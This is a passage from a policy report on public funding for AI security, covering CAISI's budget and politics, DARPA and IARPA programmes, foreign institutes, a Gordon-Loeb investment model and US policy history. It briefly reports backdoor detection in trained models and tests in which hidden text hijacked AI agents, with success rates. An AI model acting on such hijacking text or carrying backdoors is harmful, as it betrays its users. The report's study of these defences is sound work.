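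Only some of this money pays for AI security. A presentation by NIST (2026) lists five areas of focus for the centre. Two are clearly about security: the secure deployment of American AI and its protection from adversaries. The others are spreading the use of AI through the economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, and tracking competition with China. MeriTalk reported in January that Congress also told NIST to evaluate American and Chinese AI capabilities. Testing how well a Chinese model writes code might be useful to the government, but it doesn't protect AI systems from attack.

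CAISI has also lost two directors. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) reports that the head of NIST has been acting director since then and that other staff have left.

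Money is part of the recruitment problem. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July that people with the skills to test models could easily earn more in the private sector. He hoped to attract them for temporary "tours of duty" and agreed that the centre could use more resources.

In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. The centre continued to test models, but companies choosing an AI product could no longer read the results. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the administration later asked the centre's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that this will let politics influence the findings, while others hope it will bring the centre more attention and money. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence,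 or CAISSI.

### Research on attacks and defences

Military and intelligence agencies have funded much of the American research on securing AI models, usually by paying universities and companies to work on a defined problem for several years. In 2019, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) to find defences that would work against many kinds of deceptive input. The researchers also released a public set of tools for testing such defences.

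IARPA started TrojAI in the same year to detect backdoors, also called trojans, in trained models. Research teams received collections of models, some clean and some with a backdoor, and had to build software that could tell them apart. NIST tested the software. Companies that download free models also need to know whether they contain backdoors, so the results could be useful well beyond the intelligence agencies.

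DARPA's more recent programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is closer to testing than to basic research. It aims to build a red team that can attack military AI systems under realistic conditions, using physical and electronic attacks as well as changes to data. Some of its methods may help commercial developers, but few chatbot companies face threats such as sensor jamming.

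These programmes fund security research more directly than CAISI does. They are hard to add to an annual total because each covers several years of work and its costs rise and fall as teams join or finish. GARD has ended, so counting its whole budget in a 2026 figure would overstate current spending.

The NSF openly funds university research. In 2018 it gave $10 million over five years to the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning, led by Pennsylvania State University, to study attacks on machine learning and defences against them. Unlike most of the sums in this section, nearly all of that $2 million a year was for AI security as usually defined. The NSF also funds smaller projects through its general programme on secure computing, where AI is one of many topics.

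A general cut to the NSF's budget could reduce research on AI security even if nobody had decided to cut that subject. The foundation was the largest federal funder of university research in computer and information sciences in fiscal 2024, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a hearing on the science budget.

### What Congress may provide for 2027

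The administration asked for more money for CAISI in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, while seeking large cuts to the agencies around it.

| Budget line | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 | Staff positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, all activities | $1,847.1 million | $853.9 million | 2,729, falling to 2,670 |
| NIST's AI work, including CAISI | $56.0 million | $73.0 million | 93, rising to 127 |
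| CAISI alone | Up to $10 million | $27 million | Not listed separately |
| NIST's cybersecurity and privacy work | $88.0 million | $85.0 million | 199 in both years |
| NSF, all activities | About $8.8 billion | $4.0 billion | Not compared |

The administration's April request would nearly triple CAISI's budget, mainly to pay for model testing. About $11 million of the increase would expand evaluations of American and foreign systems, covering their performance, vulnerabilities and threats to national security. Another $5 million would fund researching and publishing evaluations of leading models and "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". Two months after making the request, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments.

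Finding vulnerabilities is part of AI security, so some of the $11 million would count. But the request does not separate the money for vulnerabilities from the money for performance or foreign competition, and it sets none aside for new defences.

The fall in NIST's total is less drastic than it appears, because about $663 million of the agency's 2026 budget was for one-off projects that members of Congress had requested, many of them buildings. The administration did not ask for these again. Another $175 million would come from ending a programme that helps small manufacturers. The proposed cut to the NSF, by contrast, would fall mainly on research and education.

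The House Appropriations Committee approved its own version on May 13 by 32 votes to 28, according to the committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). This version would give NIST around $1 billion and the NSF $7 billion, more than the administration wanted for either. Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill* (2026) describes the NIST amount as a $160 million cut, which makes sense only if the one-off projects are left out of the 2026 budget.

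The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its bills on November 12, including the one that covers NIST and the NSF. In its statement on that bill, the committee recommends $81.06 billion for everything in the bill, including prisons and space exploration, and expresses support for AI research at both agencies.

Congress had not passed any regular budget bill for 2027 when the fiscal year began, according to *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (The Vanguard USA, 2026). A temporary measure funds the government until December 11, largely at 2026 levels. Another might follow, according to *Senate GOP Appropriators Would Provide $40 Million for ReConnect in 2027* (Neenan, 2026). CAISI can't count on the $27 million, or on the 34 new positions planned for NIST's AI work, until Congress agrees on a full-year budget.

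A separate bill would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year. The House science committee approved it in June, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. An authorisation only permits Congress to provide money later, so the $20 million is not spending and does not add to the $27 million.

### Five billion dollars for AI in science

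The same administration has promised far more money for using AI than for securing it. In July 2026, Kratsios told Congress that the government would spend $5 billion under the Genesis Mission to speed up scientific research with AI. The money would pay for research awards, datasets and facilities, according to Kovac's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026).

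The pledge is 500 times CAISI's annual budget and almost 90 times NIST's whole AI budget for 2026. Both ratios probably exaggerate the difference. Kovac's article gives no period for the $5 billion, and if the government spent it over five years, the first ratio would fall to 100. The money will also come from the budgets of the NSF, NASA and other agencies, so some of it may be existing research funding under a new name. The CAISI and NIST figures also don't include military and classified work on AI security.

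The gap is very large even after generous allowances for all this. If the government spent $100 million a year on AI security across all its agencies, ten times what CAISI receives, the Genesis Mission would still get ten times as much each year over five years.

### Britain

The UK probably has the largest publicly funded institute of this kind. In July 2026, Transformer reported that the UK AI Security Institute had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. In November, the Associated Press reported that CAISI's annual budget was about one eighth of the UK institute's. The ratios differ mainly because Transformer included the loan in CAISI's budget. The UK institute's budget would be a little under $90 million by Transformer's ratio (almost six times $15 million) and about $80 million by the AP's (eight times $10 million).

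The British institute grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in 2023 with an initial £100 million. It tests models and does security research, including work on the 2025 poisoning study and the public contests to hijack AI agents. It also examines whether models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon. That work concerns attacks that use AI, not attacks on AI systems, so the full $80 million or more should not count as spending on securing AI.

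Some evidence suggests that the British institute's larger budget produces more results. Transformer notes that the system cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the institute and none found by CAISI. However, system cards are selective, and CAISI may have reported flaws privately. The institute also has closer links to other parts of government, including the National Cyber Security Centre, so money may not be the only reason for the difference.

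Britain also has a smaller body, the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government launched in November 2024 with £8.22 million, then worth about $10 million. That was about as much as CAISI's budget for a full year. The laboratory's partners include the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford and Queen's University Belfast, where researchers had just completed the government's review of the literature on attacks. Most of its work is research, but its remit also includes using AI to improve cyber defence.

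### The European Union and other countries

The European Commission aims to invest about €1 billion a year in AI through two programmes, Horizon Europe and Digital Europe. It does not publish a total for how much of that goes to securing AI systems. The European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA), a network of universities and companies that clearly focuses on the subject, began in 2022 with about €7.5 million from the EU for three years. That is about €2.5 million a year, or 0.25 percent of the Commission's target. Other projects study attacks on AI too, so the share spent on security must be higher.

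Several other governments have published budgets for AI safety institutes. In 2024, Canada set aside C$50 million over five years for an institute that covers AI safety in general. That was about 2 percent of a C$2.4 billion package that went mostly to computing power for AI. Australia announced A$29.9 million for a similar institute in late 2025. Singapore put S$50 million into a Digital Trust Centre in 2022 and later made the centre its AI safety institute. Some of that money pays for ways to share data without revealing personal details, which has little to do with hijacked agents.

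| Country and body | Sum and period | What the money mainly buys |
|---|---|---|
| United States, CAISI | Up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, plus about $5 million from a loan | Model testing, with some work on standards and security |
| United States, Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning | $10 million over five years from 2018 | Security research |
| United States, ACTION institute | $20 million, announced in 2023 | Research on using AI to defend networks |
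| United Kingdom, AI Security Institute | About $80 million to $90 million a year in 2026, estimated from CAISI's budget | Model testing and security research |
| United Kingdom, Laboratory for AI Security Research | £8.22 million at its launch in 2024 | Mostly security research |
| European Union, ELSA | About €7.5 million over three years from 2022 | Research on security and safety |
| Canada, AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years from 2024 | Safety research and testing |
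| Australia, AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million, announced in 2025 | Safety testing and advice |
| Singapore, Digital Trust Centre | S$50 million, announced in 2022 | Research on privacy and trustworthy AI |

These sums can't be added together because some cover one year and others five, and the British figure includes work that other countries would pay for through universities or intelligence agencies. The table omits classified programmes, which may be among the largest.

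Even so, the British institute stands out. Canada's budget averages C$10 million a year, and the EU's network received less than that. None of the three projects in the table devoted mainly to research on attacks and defences received more than about $10 million in total at its start, and for two of them that money had to last several years.

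## Do governments spend too little?

A government spends too little on AI security if one more dollar would prevent more than a dollar of loss. The estimate that less than 1 percent of AI research money goes to security can't by itself show that spending is too low. For example, if a government doubled its budget for AI weather forecasting, the security share would fall even though chatbots would be no easier to attack.

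To apply the definition, a government needs to know how much attacks will cost and how far that cost would fall if it spent more. Nobody has measured either well. But economists have a simple model of the same choice for a single firm, and it shows why a firm that budgets sensibly for itself can still spend too little for everyone else.

### A budget for one firm

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, consider a firm with something worth protecting, such as a customer list. If the firm spends nothing more on security, attackers will breach it with probability *v*, and a breach will cost the firm *L*. The expected loss is therefore *vL*. Spending *z* on security lowers the probability to *S*(*z*, *v*), which makes the firm's expected total cost

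*S*(*z*, *v*)*L* + *z*.

The firm should choose the *z* that minimizes this sum. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the dollar before it, and that no amount of money removes the risk entirely. The firm should therefore keep spending until the next dollar saves one dollar of expected loss.

Suppose a company that sells an AI assistant has a 20 percent chance of a breach that would cost it $100 million, so *v* = 0.2 and its expected loss is $20 million. If it spends *z* million dollars on security, the chance of a breach falls to *S* = *v*/(*z* + 1). Its total expected cost, in millions of dollars, is then 20/(*z* + 1) + *z*, which is smallest when (*z* + 1)² = 20, or *z* = √20 − 1 ≈ 3.5. Spending $3.5 million cuts the chance of a breach to about 4.5 percent. The company could reduce the risk further, but each extra dollar would reduce its expected loss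 by less than a dollar.

*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide to the model, uses the same function and numbers but limits spending to whole millions of dollars. Its answer is $4 million. The fourth million saves exactly $1 million, so the firm would do equally well spending $3 million.

### The 37 percent bound and its exceptions

The company in the example spends 17 percent of its expected loss. Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad families of functions, the best *z* never exceeds *vL*/*e*, or about 37 percent of the expected loss, where *e* is about 2.718. The families are *v*/(α*z* + 1)^β and *v*^(α*z* + 1), where α and β measure how much protection the spending buys.

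The limit is often lower. When β = 1, as in the example, the best *z* is (√(α*vL*) − 1)/α. This is at most 25 percent of *vL*, a maximum it reaches when α*vL* = 4.

Mathematicians have since extended the 37 percent bound to many other functions, but it doesn't always hold. Kjell Hausken found the first counterexamples by changing several of the model's assumptions, including the one that returns always diminish. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, then found a counterexample that keeps all the original assumptions and justifies spending almost 50 percent of the expected loss.

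Willemson starts with a threat that the firm can remove completely by spending an amount *b*, so that *S* = *v*(1 − *z*/*b*)^*k* until *z* reaches *b*, and zero after that. This can justify spending at most ((*k* − 1)/*k*)^(*k* − 1) of the expected loss, a share that approaches 50 percent as *k* falls towards 2. A small change to the end of the curve keeps the risk just above zero, as Gordon and Loeb require, without affecting the result. If the curve's second derivative can jump, *k* can fall towards 1 and the share can approach 100 percent. Each dollar then removes almost as much risk as the one before, so it is worth spending until hardly any risk is left.

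The bound is therefore a rule of thumb for firms and a poor guide for governments. Gordon and Loeb say they did not intend the model for national or public assets, or for catastrophic losses. They also assume that the firm already has basic security, so new measures have no fixed costs. A data centre built to keep out foreign intelligence services would have very large fixed costs.

### Losses that fall on other people

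The company in the example counted only its own losses. Suppose a breach would also cost its customers and others $150 million. The total expected loss is then 0.2 × $250 million, or $50 million. The sum to minimise becomes 50/(*z* + 1) + *z*, and the best budget for society is √50 − 1, or about $6.1 million.

| Million dollars spent | Expected loss it saves the company | Expected loss it saves everyone, including the company |
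|---|---|---|
| First | $10.0 million | $25.0 million |
| Second | $3.3 million | $8.3 million |
| Third | $1.7 million | $4.2 million |
| Fourth | $1.0 million | $2.5 million |
| Fifth | $0.7 million | $1.7 million |
| Sixth | $0.5 million | $1.2 million |
| Seventh | $0.4 million | $0.9 million |

If the company stops at $3.5 million, it is underinvesting by the definition above, because its next dollar would prevent $2.50 of expected losses, only one dollar of which would be its own. Spending another $2.6 million would prevent $4.1 million of expected losses, but only $1.6 million of that would be the company's. It would end up about $1 million worse off, so it has no financial reason to spend more. The best budget also rises more slowly than the losses, so losses 2.5 times as large justify only 1.75 times the spending.

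The White House's Council of Economic Advisers reached the same conclusion about computer security in general. Its report *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) warns that such spillovers may lead to "rational underinvestment" by private firms. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies have less reason to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. It adds that a company may lose customers to a less careful rival if it delays a release for more testing.

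In 2026, hackers used a stolen AI key to break into a French retail chain. They had found such keys at companies that supplied software to other businesses. A supplier deciding how well to guard its customers' keys would have had little reason to budget for the losses of a retailer it might never have dealt with.

Incentives to invest in safety also differ along the AI supply chain. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it for customer service. The businesses pay for any accidents, and competition generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may invest too little because it bargains over its fee and so captures only part of what a safer model is worth to its customers.

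The accidents Tsoy considers are harms such as bad legal advice and offensive answers, not attacks, although the cost formula has the same form as one of Gordon and Loeb's. A developer can do more than its customers and still do less than it should, since its work protects all of them at once. The result is therefore compatible with surveys in which businesses that bought AI were less prepared than its leading developers.

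### Four ways to close the gap

A gap between what is profitable for a firm and what benefits society gives governments a reason to act, but not always to spend public money. They can fund research, run shared tests, make companies liable for harm, or impose standards.

The case for public research is that everyone can use the results, so a company that pays for them cannot charge everyone who benefits. *Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity* (2026) compares this with vaccination, which governments fund because it also protects people who were not vaccinated. Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, says companies will fix a chatbot that gives bad customer service, because that loses them money. They are less likely to fund long projects to keep out foreign states, or research on failures among many interacting agents,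 where it may be unclear who is liable.

A public laboratory can test a model once for thousands of businesses that use it, most of which could not do the testing themselves. But those businesses benefit directly only if they can see the results, and in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

Liability can give a company a financial reason to spend more on security. If the company in the example had to compensate everyone for the $150 million, its best security budget would rise to $6.1 million without any public spending. Liability works only if victims discover the attack and can prove who was at fault, and the victim of a hidden prompt may notice nothing. In Tsoy's model, fines increase investment in safety, but they reduce profits and may slow the adoption of AI.

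Mandatory standards don't depend on victims going to court, but the regulator has to set them at the right level. In the example, a rule that forced the company to spend $11 million would leave society worse off than no rule. Tsoy finds that moderate requirements can raise the industry's profits, while very strict ones may drive the provider out of the market.

Compulsory insurance could combine some of these remedies. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls public grants essential for safety research but suggests an insurance mandate could also help. If AI companies had to insure themselves through a mutual insurer they owned together, they would in effect be paying into a joint research venture.

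Some protection needs the government's direct involvement. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) discusses what it would take to reach the highest of RAND's five security levels, which means protecting model weights from the top-priority operations of the most capable states. A company cannot run its own counterintelligence service or designate a classified site. Each added layer of security also costs much more than the last, while much of the benefit goes to the country as a whole. The paper therefore proposes that governments share the cost, build common facilities, or promise to buy from companies that reach a given level.

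Three of the paper's 12 authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and governments, and two of the three founded it. The paper discloses that Irregular could profit from the recommendations. The economic argument doesn't depend on trusting Irregular, but outsiders have more reason to be cautious about the company's judgement of how much security is enough.

### What would CAISI need?

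No published estimate covers everything a government should spend on AI security. The most detailed figures are for CAISI, whose budget for fiscal 2026 was about $15 million, including a loan.

| Proposal | Annual sum | What it would pay for | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million | CAISI as the bill defines it, from 2027 to 2032 | Amount written into the bill |
| Institute for Progress, limited version | $26 million | Basic model tests and baseline standards | Cost of staff, computing and contracts for a short list of tasks |
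| Institute for Progress, full version | $84 million | Everything the administration has asked of CAISI | The same method for the full list |
| Federation of American Scientists | $67 million to $155 million, after $155 million to $275 million for setting up | A larger centre with its own high-security computers | Staff and facilities, set beside the budgets of similar bodies |
| Representative Jay Obernolte | About $100 million | The work the bill gives CAISI | His judgement of the workload |

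The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimated how many people the centre would need for each task it had been given by the administration's AI Action Plan and the commerce secretary. It assumed that a technical specialist would cost about $350,000 a year, including overheads. It also talked to organisations that test models and compared its staffing with that of the UK AI Security Institute. Developing tests and standards would cost $24.6 million, running the tests and monitoring the field $13.7 million, sharing results and working with industry $10.2 million, and bringing experts into government $3.5 million. The remaining $32 million or so would go to management, support staff, computing, contracts and other overheads.

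IFP also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the share of the government budget that Britain spends on its institute. This comparison has the same weakness as the 1 percent figure. Testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one, so there is no reason for the budget to grow with the size of the government.

In *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) proposes a centre with 80 to 150 technical staff that would test AI models and warn the president about emergencies. Some of its tests would require a copy of a model's weights, and storing those would make the centre a target for spies. It would therefore need a facility that is cut off from outside networks and could withstand attacks by the most capable states. FAS cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced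 chips would be enough for the centre, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train one of its models.

Obernolte, a California Republican, wrote the bill that would establish CAISI in law. In June 2026 he called its $20 million a year "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew it, conceding it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required", Roll Call reported. A month later he told a hearing that the right figure would be closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop. The committee's Republican chairman had said he favoured more than $20 million, and its senior Democrat said she would have supported the amendment.

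FAS, Obernolte and IFP's full version each propose more than four times the current budget, but their figures aren't independent measurements of the same thing. FAS wants a centre focused on catastrophic risks, such as AI that helps someone build a biological weapon. The work IFP proposes includes tracking China's progress in AI. Only part of either budget would protect commercial AI systems from attack.

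None of the proposals estimates how much loss the money would prevent, so none shows underinvestment as defined here. Raising CAISI's budget from $15 million to $84 million would cost $69 million a year. If distillation costs American developers $2 billion a year, at the low end of the "billions" that US officials have suggested, the increase would pay for itself by preventing 3.5 percent of that loss. But it isn't clear how testing models would stop rivals from copying them, and developers already have reasons to pay for that protection themselves.

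The estimates do support the narrower conclusion that CAISI has too little money for its work. Even IFP's limited version would cost $11 million more than the centre has, and the administration's own request for 2027, $27 million, is close to that version's cost.

Kraprayoon proposes that agencies move 5 to 10 percent of their existing AI research funds to research on security and reliability. If the federal government spends about $3 billion a year on AI research, that would be $150 million to $300 million, which is more than either IFP or Obernolte wants for CAISI. Kraprayoon doesn't explain why it should be 5 to 10 percent, and reliability includes a lot besides protection against attacks. The money would also come from other AI research, and Kraprayoon doesn't compare the value of that research with the gain in security.

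### Don't companies already pay for this?

Private spending is much larger than any of these public budgets. Gartner (2026), a market research company, forecasts that organisations worldwide will spend $2.8 billion on products for securing AI in 2026 and $4.8 billion in 2027. The 2026 figure is about 190 times CAISI's budget and 34 times what IFP recommends.

| Type of product | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
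| AI application security | $508 million | $851 million |
| AI usage control | $433 million | $749 million |
| AI governance platforms | $275 million | $462 million |
| AI gateways | $251 million | $429 million |
| Other | $1,368 million | $2,292 million |
| Total | $2,835 million | $4,783 million |

Almost half of the total is in the "other" category, so it is hard to tell what customers are buying. The market also includes regulatory compliance tools, which may do little to stop an attacker. On the other hand, a count of products sold would leave out the salaries of security staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Upadhyay, Canales and colleagues (2025), in *Forecast*, expected spending on all information security to reach $244 billion in 2026, and products for securing AI would be about 1.2 percent of that.

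Companies also know their own systems better than any agency does. They can see failed attacks in their logs and retrain a model within weeks. If a government pays for work companies would have done anyway, the public gains little. In Tsoy's model, businesses similarly invest less of their own money when the provider invests more, although total investment doesn't fall.

But a large private market doesn't close the gap in the example. A business buys a gateway to protect itself and, like the invented company, doesn't budget for other people's losses. It also has no reason to publish what it learns. Public money does the most good where companies would not have paid, so open research and independent tests are a better use of it than subsidies for products that already sell well.

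### Would more money help?

Documented losses from attacks on AI are still modest. The largest specific sum in any known case is the $77 million from the Shanghai tax fraud. A government that considered only such cases would struggle to justify spending even $84 million a year.

Gekker and colleagues reply that public disclosures cover "only a fraction of actual attack activity", particularly for attacks on the most advanced systems. This is plausible, but they do not estimate the fraction, and unknown losses can't justify an unlimited budget. A better reply is that money spent now protects against future losses. Gekker and colleagues expect it to take five years or more to secure a developer against the most determined states, so a government that starts only after large losses will wait years for that protection.

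Agencies might also be unable to spend the money well. CAISI lost two directors in 2026, and the people it needs can earn far more at the companies whose models they would test. H.R. 9363 would cap the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the cap, but withdrew that too.

More money would solve part of this problem. IFP's budget assumes pay at or above the top of the normal federal scale, and NIST has legal authority to pay senior researchers more than that. Agencies can also fund people without employing them. Kraprayoon proposes a fellowship that would support doctoral students and bring researchers into government for fixed terms to award small grants quickly. It would cost about $40 million a year, including grants, but could start with $5 million to $10 million. Neither measure would help much with political interference,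 which more money cannot fix. A sudden increase for CAISI alone would therefore be riskier than a gradual one shared with universities.

Another objection is that money can't buy a defence that nobody has found. Gordon and Loeb's model supports this up to a point. With the breach function *v*^(α*z* + 1), protecting a very vulnerable system costs so much that the best budget is zero. In one case with a possible loss of $400,000, spending makes sense only if the chance of a breach is between about 10 and 70 percent. A company whose agent will follow almost any skilled attacker's instructions may do better to remove the agent's access to private data than to buy another filter.

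This is a good argument against buying weak products but a weaker one against funding research. A filter reduces risk using today's methods, while successful research improves those methods, so every later dollar buys more protection. IFP notes that testing for backdoors and resistance to attack is still an open research problem, and concludes that many more people could usefully work on it.

How much progress a given sum would buy is less certain. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists which research areas would improve substantially with $10 million over two years. Supply-chain security and access control scored high on importance but low on this question. *Expert Survey* concludes that such areas need the kind of large, long-term investments that usually come from governments. A low score could also mean that money isn't the main obstacle, in which case a larger grant would put more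 money at risk of being wasted.

The last objection is that ordinary security may matter more than new research, as the worst incidents of 2026 suggest. Gekker and colleagues cite a World Economic Forum survey in which 66 percent of organisations expected AI to have a significant effect on cybersecurity within a year, but only 37 percent had a process for assessing the security of AI.

This objection is largely right, but it is about what governments should buy first, not whether they should spend. More than 20 leaders and specialists took part in the interviews and workshop behind *AI Security Priorities*. They judged the most cost-effective project to be a public collection of trustworthy security tools and guidance, with a short section for developers who aren't security experts. One person or a small team could start it. They ranked standards for testing AI systems by attacking them second,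 and plans for responding to incidents third.

When asked what mattered most, the same people ranked a national strategy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI first, and the collection of tools was not in their top ten. Sharing information about incidents and managing the risks of agents were on both lists. These two tasks depend more on organisation than on scientific discovery, and a government could begin either without deciding how much funding CAISI should receive.

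## Which recommendations has the United States adopted?

The United States has mostly adopted recommendations for guidance, testing and voluntary cooperation. It twice wrote rules that would have made AI developers account for the security of their models, but the new administration cancelled both in 2025. Much of the newest federal policy instead addresses the danger that AI will help people break into other computers.

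### What the two reviews asked for

In 2021, after warning about attacks on commercial AI, NSCAI made two recommendations. It recommended a national framework for "AI assurance", its term for the science of defending AI against attack. Under the framework, every government agency would work out how someone could attack its key AI systems and how to defend them. NSCAI also recommended dedicated red teams. Because few people had the skills, it suggested that the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence consider forming teams that many projects could share.

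Both recommendations were about the government's own AI. Other customers of a commercial product would benefit only if an agency bought the product, found a flaw and got the supplier to fix it.

The broader 2023 report by Musser and colleagues came out of a July 2022 workshop, where specialists from industry, universities and government discussed how flaws in AI differ from flaws in ordinary software. Musser and colleagues recommended that companies share information about attacks, that regulators explain how AI flaws fit into existing rules, and that the government pay for open-source security tools and provide test beds. They did not ask for a comprehensive new law, because they thought legal understanding of the subject was too immature.

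The two reviews are not fully independent, because Ram Shankar Siva Kumar of Microsoft helped organise the workshop and co-wrote two of the three sources behind the commission's claims about attacks.

### Guidance that nobody has to follow

The nearest thing to a national framework is the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023. Congress had ordered it in a law enacted two months before the commission's final report, so it can't be credited to the commission. The framework is voluntary and describes how an organisation should identify, measure and manage the risks of its AI, with security as one of the seven qualities it covers.

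Musser and colleagues called the framework an important step, but found federal guidance on AI security vague and lacking in concrete countermeasures. NIST has since addressed part of this problem. Besides its taxonomy of attacks, it published secure development practices for generative AI in July 2024. In August 2025 it proposed "overlays", which are sets of security controls for particular uses of AI, such as a single agent or several agents working together.

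In May 2026, US agencies and their counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK issued joint guidance on AI agents, according to ExecutiveGov. The guidance recommends introducing agents gradually and keeping people in charge of them.

NIST also runs a consortium that began in 2023 with more than 280 organisations. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) lists six task groups for the renamed consortium. Only one group's description mentions vulnerabilities in AI systems, and that group deals with language models for intelligence analysis.

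An agency can therefore find most of the information the commission wanted it to have, but no general rule requires it to draw up a threat framework. White House instructions from April 2025 require agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it and to monitor it afterwards. The instructions cover many kinds of failure, and an agency could comply without considering how someone might attack the system.

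### Two rules that did not last

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, went further than either review had asked. It required companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to tell the Commerce Department who held the model's weights, how the weights were protected, and how the training process was protected against sophisticated attackers. No model known at the time had used that much computing. The companies also had to hand over the results of red-team tests.

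The order gave the department 90 days to start collecting this information. The department sent its first requests in early 2024 and proposed a rule for quarterly reports that September, but never completed it. NIST had 270 days to write guidance and met the deadline with its July 2024 publications.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Linklaters, a law firm, describes this as part of a move to a lighter approach to AI regulation. The reporting duty ended with the order, so companies no longer have to tell anyone whether they follow NIST's guidance. They can still use the guidance, because its publication didn't depend on the order.

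The second rule lasted even less time. In the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued an export rule that set security conditions for storing the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it.

Neither rule lasted long enough to show whether it would have made models safer. The 2023 order asked companies to describe their protections but did not require a particular level of protection. Still, it would have given officials comparable information from several developers, which is hard to get otherwise.

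### Red teams and test beds

The government now has several red teams but nothing like the shared service the commission suggested. DARPA's SABER programme is building a red team for military AI. The Pentagon has also tried recruiting outsiders. In a pilot it reported in January 2025, more than 200 clinicians and analysts tested chatbots for military medicine and found over 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases. That total includes ordinary failures as well as attacks, so it isn't a count of security flaws.

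The most useful work for commercial customers has come from NIST's AI testing centre, founded as the AI Safety Institute and later renamed CAISI. In January 2025, it reported testing how easily hidden text could hijack an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best existing attack in its benchmark worked 11 percent of the time, but after experts wrote new attacks for that model, the best one worked 81 percent of the time. Later that year, OpenAI said the centre had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that, combined with a hijacking attack, let an intruder control the agent's computer about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within a business day.

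These results are what Musser and colleagues hoped for when they urged the government to do more than write standards. They wanted it to follow the example of NIST's long-running test of face-recognition products, which is voluntary and open to any developer. They proposed picking a few high-risk uses of AI and building tools that vendors could use to audit their own models. NIST does offer Dioptra, free software for testing how well a model resists attack, but there is nothing yet for AI agents like the face-recognition test, with its regular public results. The administration's decision in June 2026 to stop the centre from publishing assessments has made such a test less likely.

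The centre's agreements with developers also have a different emphasis. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, describes voluntary testing before release that concentrates on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. Those tests mostly examine what a person could do with a model, though they can include attempts to get past its safeguards. A model that gives a bioterrorist no useful help may still be easy to hijack through an email.

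### Sharing news of attacks

When Musser and colleagues wrote in 2023, a company that noticed an attack on its AI had few trusted places to report it. Workshop participants from industry and government said they would benefit from regular exchanges. Some feared that publicity would discourage companies from looking for flaws.

The government has since made three attempts to improve this. In January 2025, the cybersecurity agency CISA published a playbook on how companies could voluntarily report AI incidents and vulnerabilities to it. That June, a presidential order on cybersecurity gave the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence director until November 1, 2025, to include AI flaws and compromises in their normal systems for tracking vulnerabilities. This closely matches the workshop's advice to extend existing processes instead of creating separate ones. The order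 didn't require a public report, so outsiders cannot tell how fully the agencies complied.

The third attempt was in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* summarises the plan as a strategy for faster innovation, more infrastructure, and leadership in diplomacy and security. The plan proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about threats to AI across all critical industries. Banks, hospitals and other industries already have such centres, where members warn each other about attacks.

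The plan also proposed federal guidance on responding to AI-specific flaws, a DARPA-led research programme that included resistance to attack, and an intelligence-community standard on what the commission calls AI assurance. It set no deadlines and provided no money for any of them. The June 2026 executive order would have been an obvious place to set up the AI-ISAC, but it doesn't mention it.

Companies also need to know that they won't be sued for sharing what they find. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives them some protection, but it has repeatedly lapsed and been temporarily extended, according to the law-firm analysis published by Mondaq. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) reported that the act was again close to expiring in mid-November 2026. Company lawyers deciding whether to join a new scheme therefore have to consider whether the protection will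 still exist in a month.

### The law on attacking AI, and money for tools

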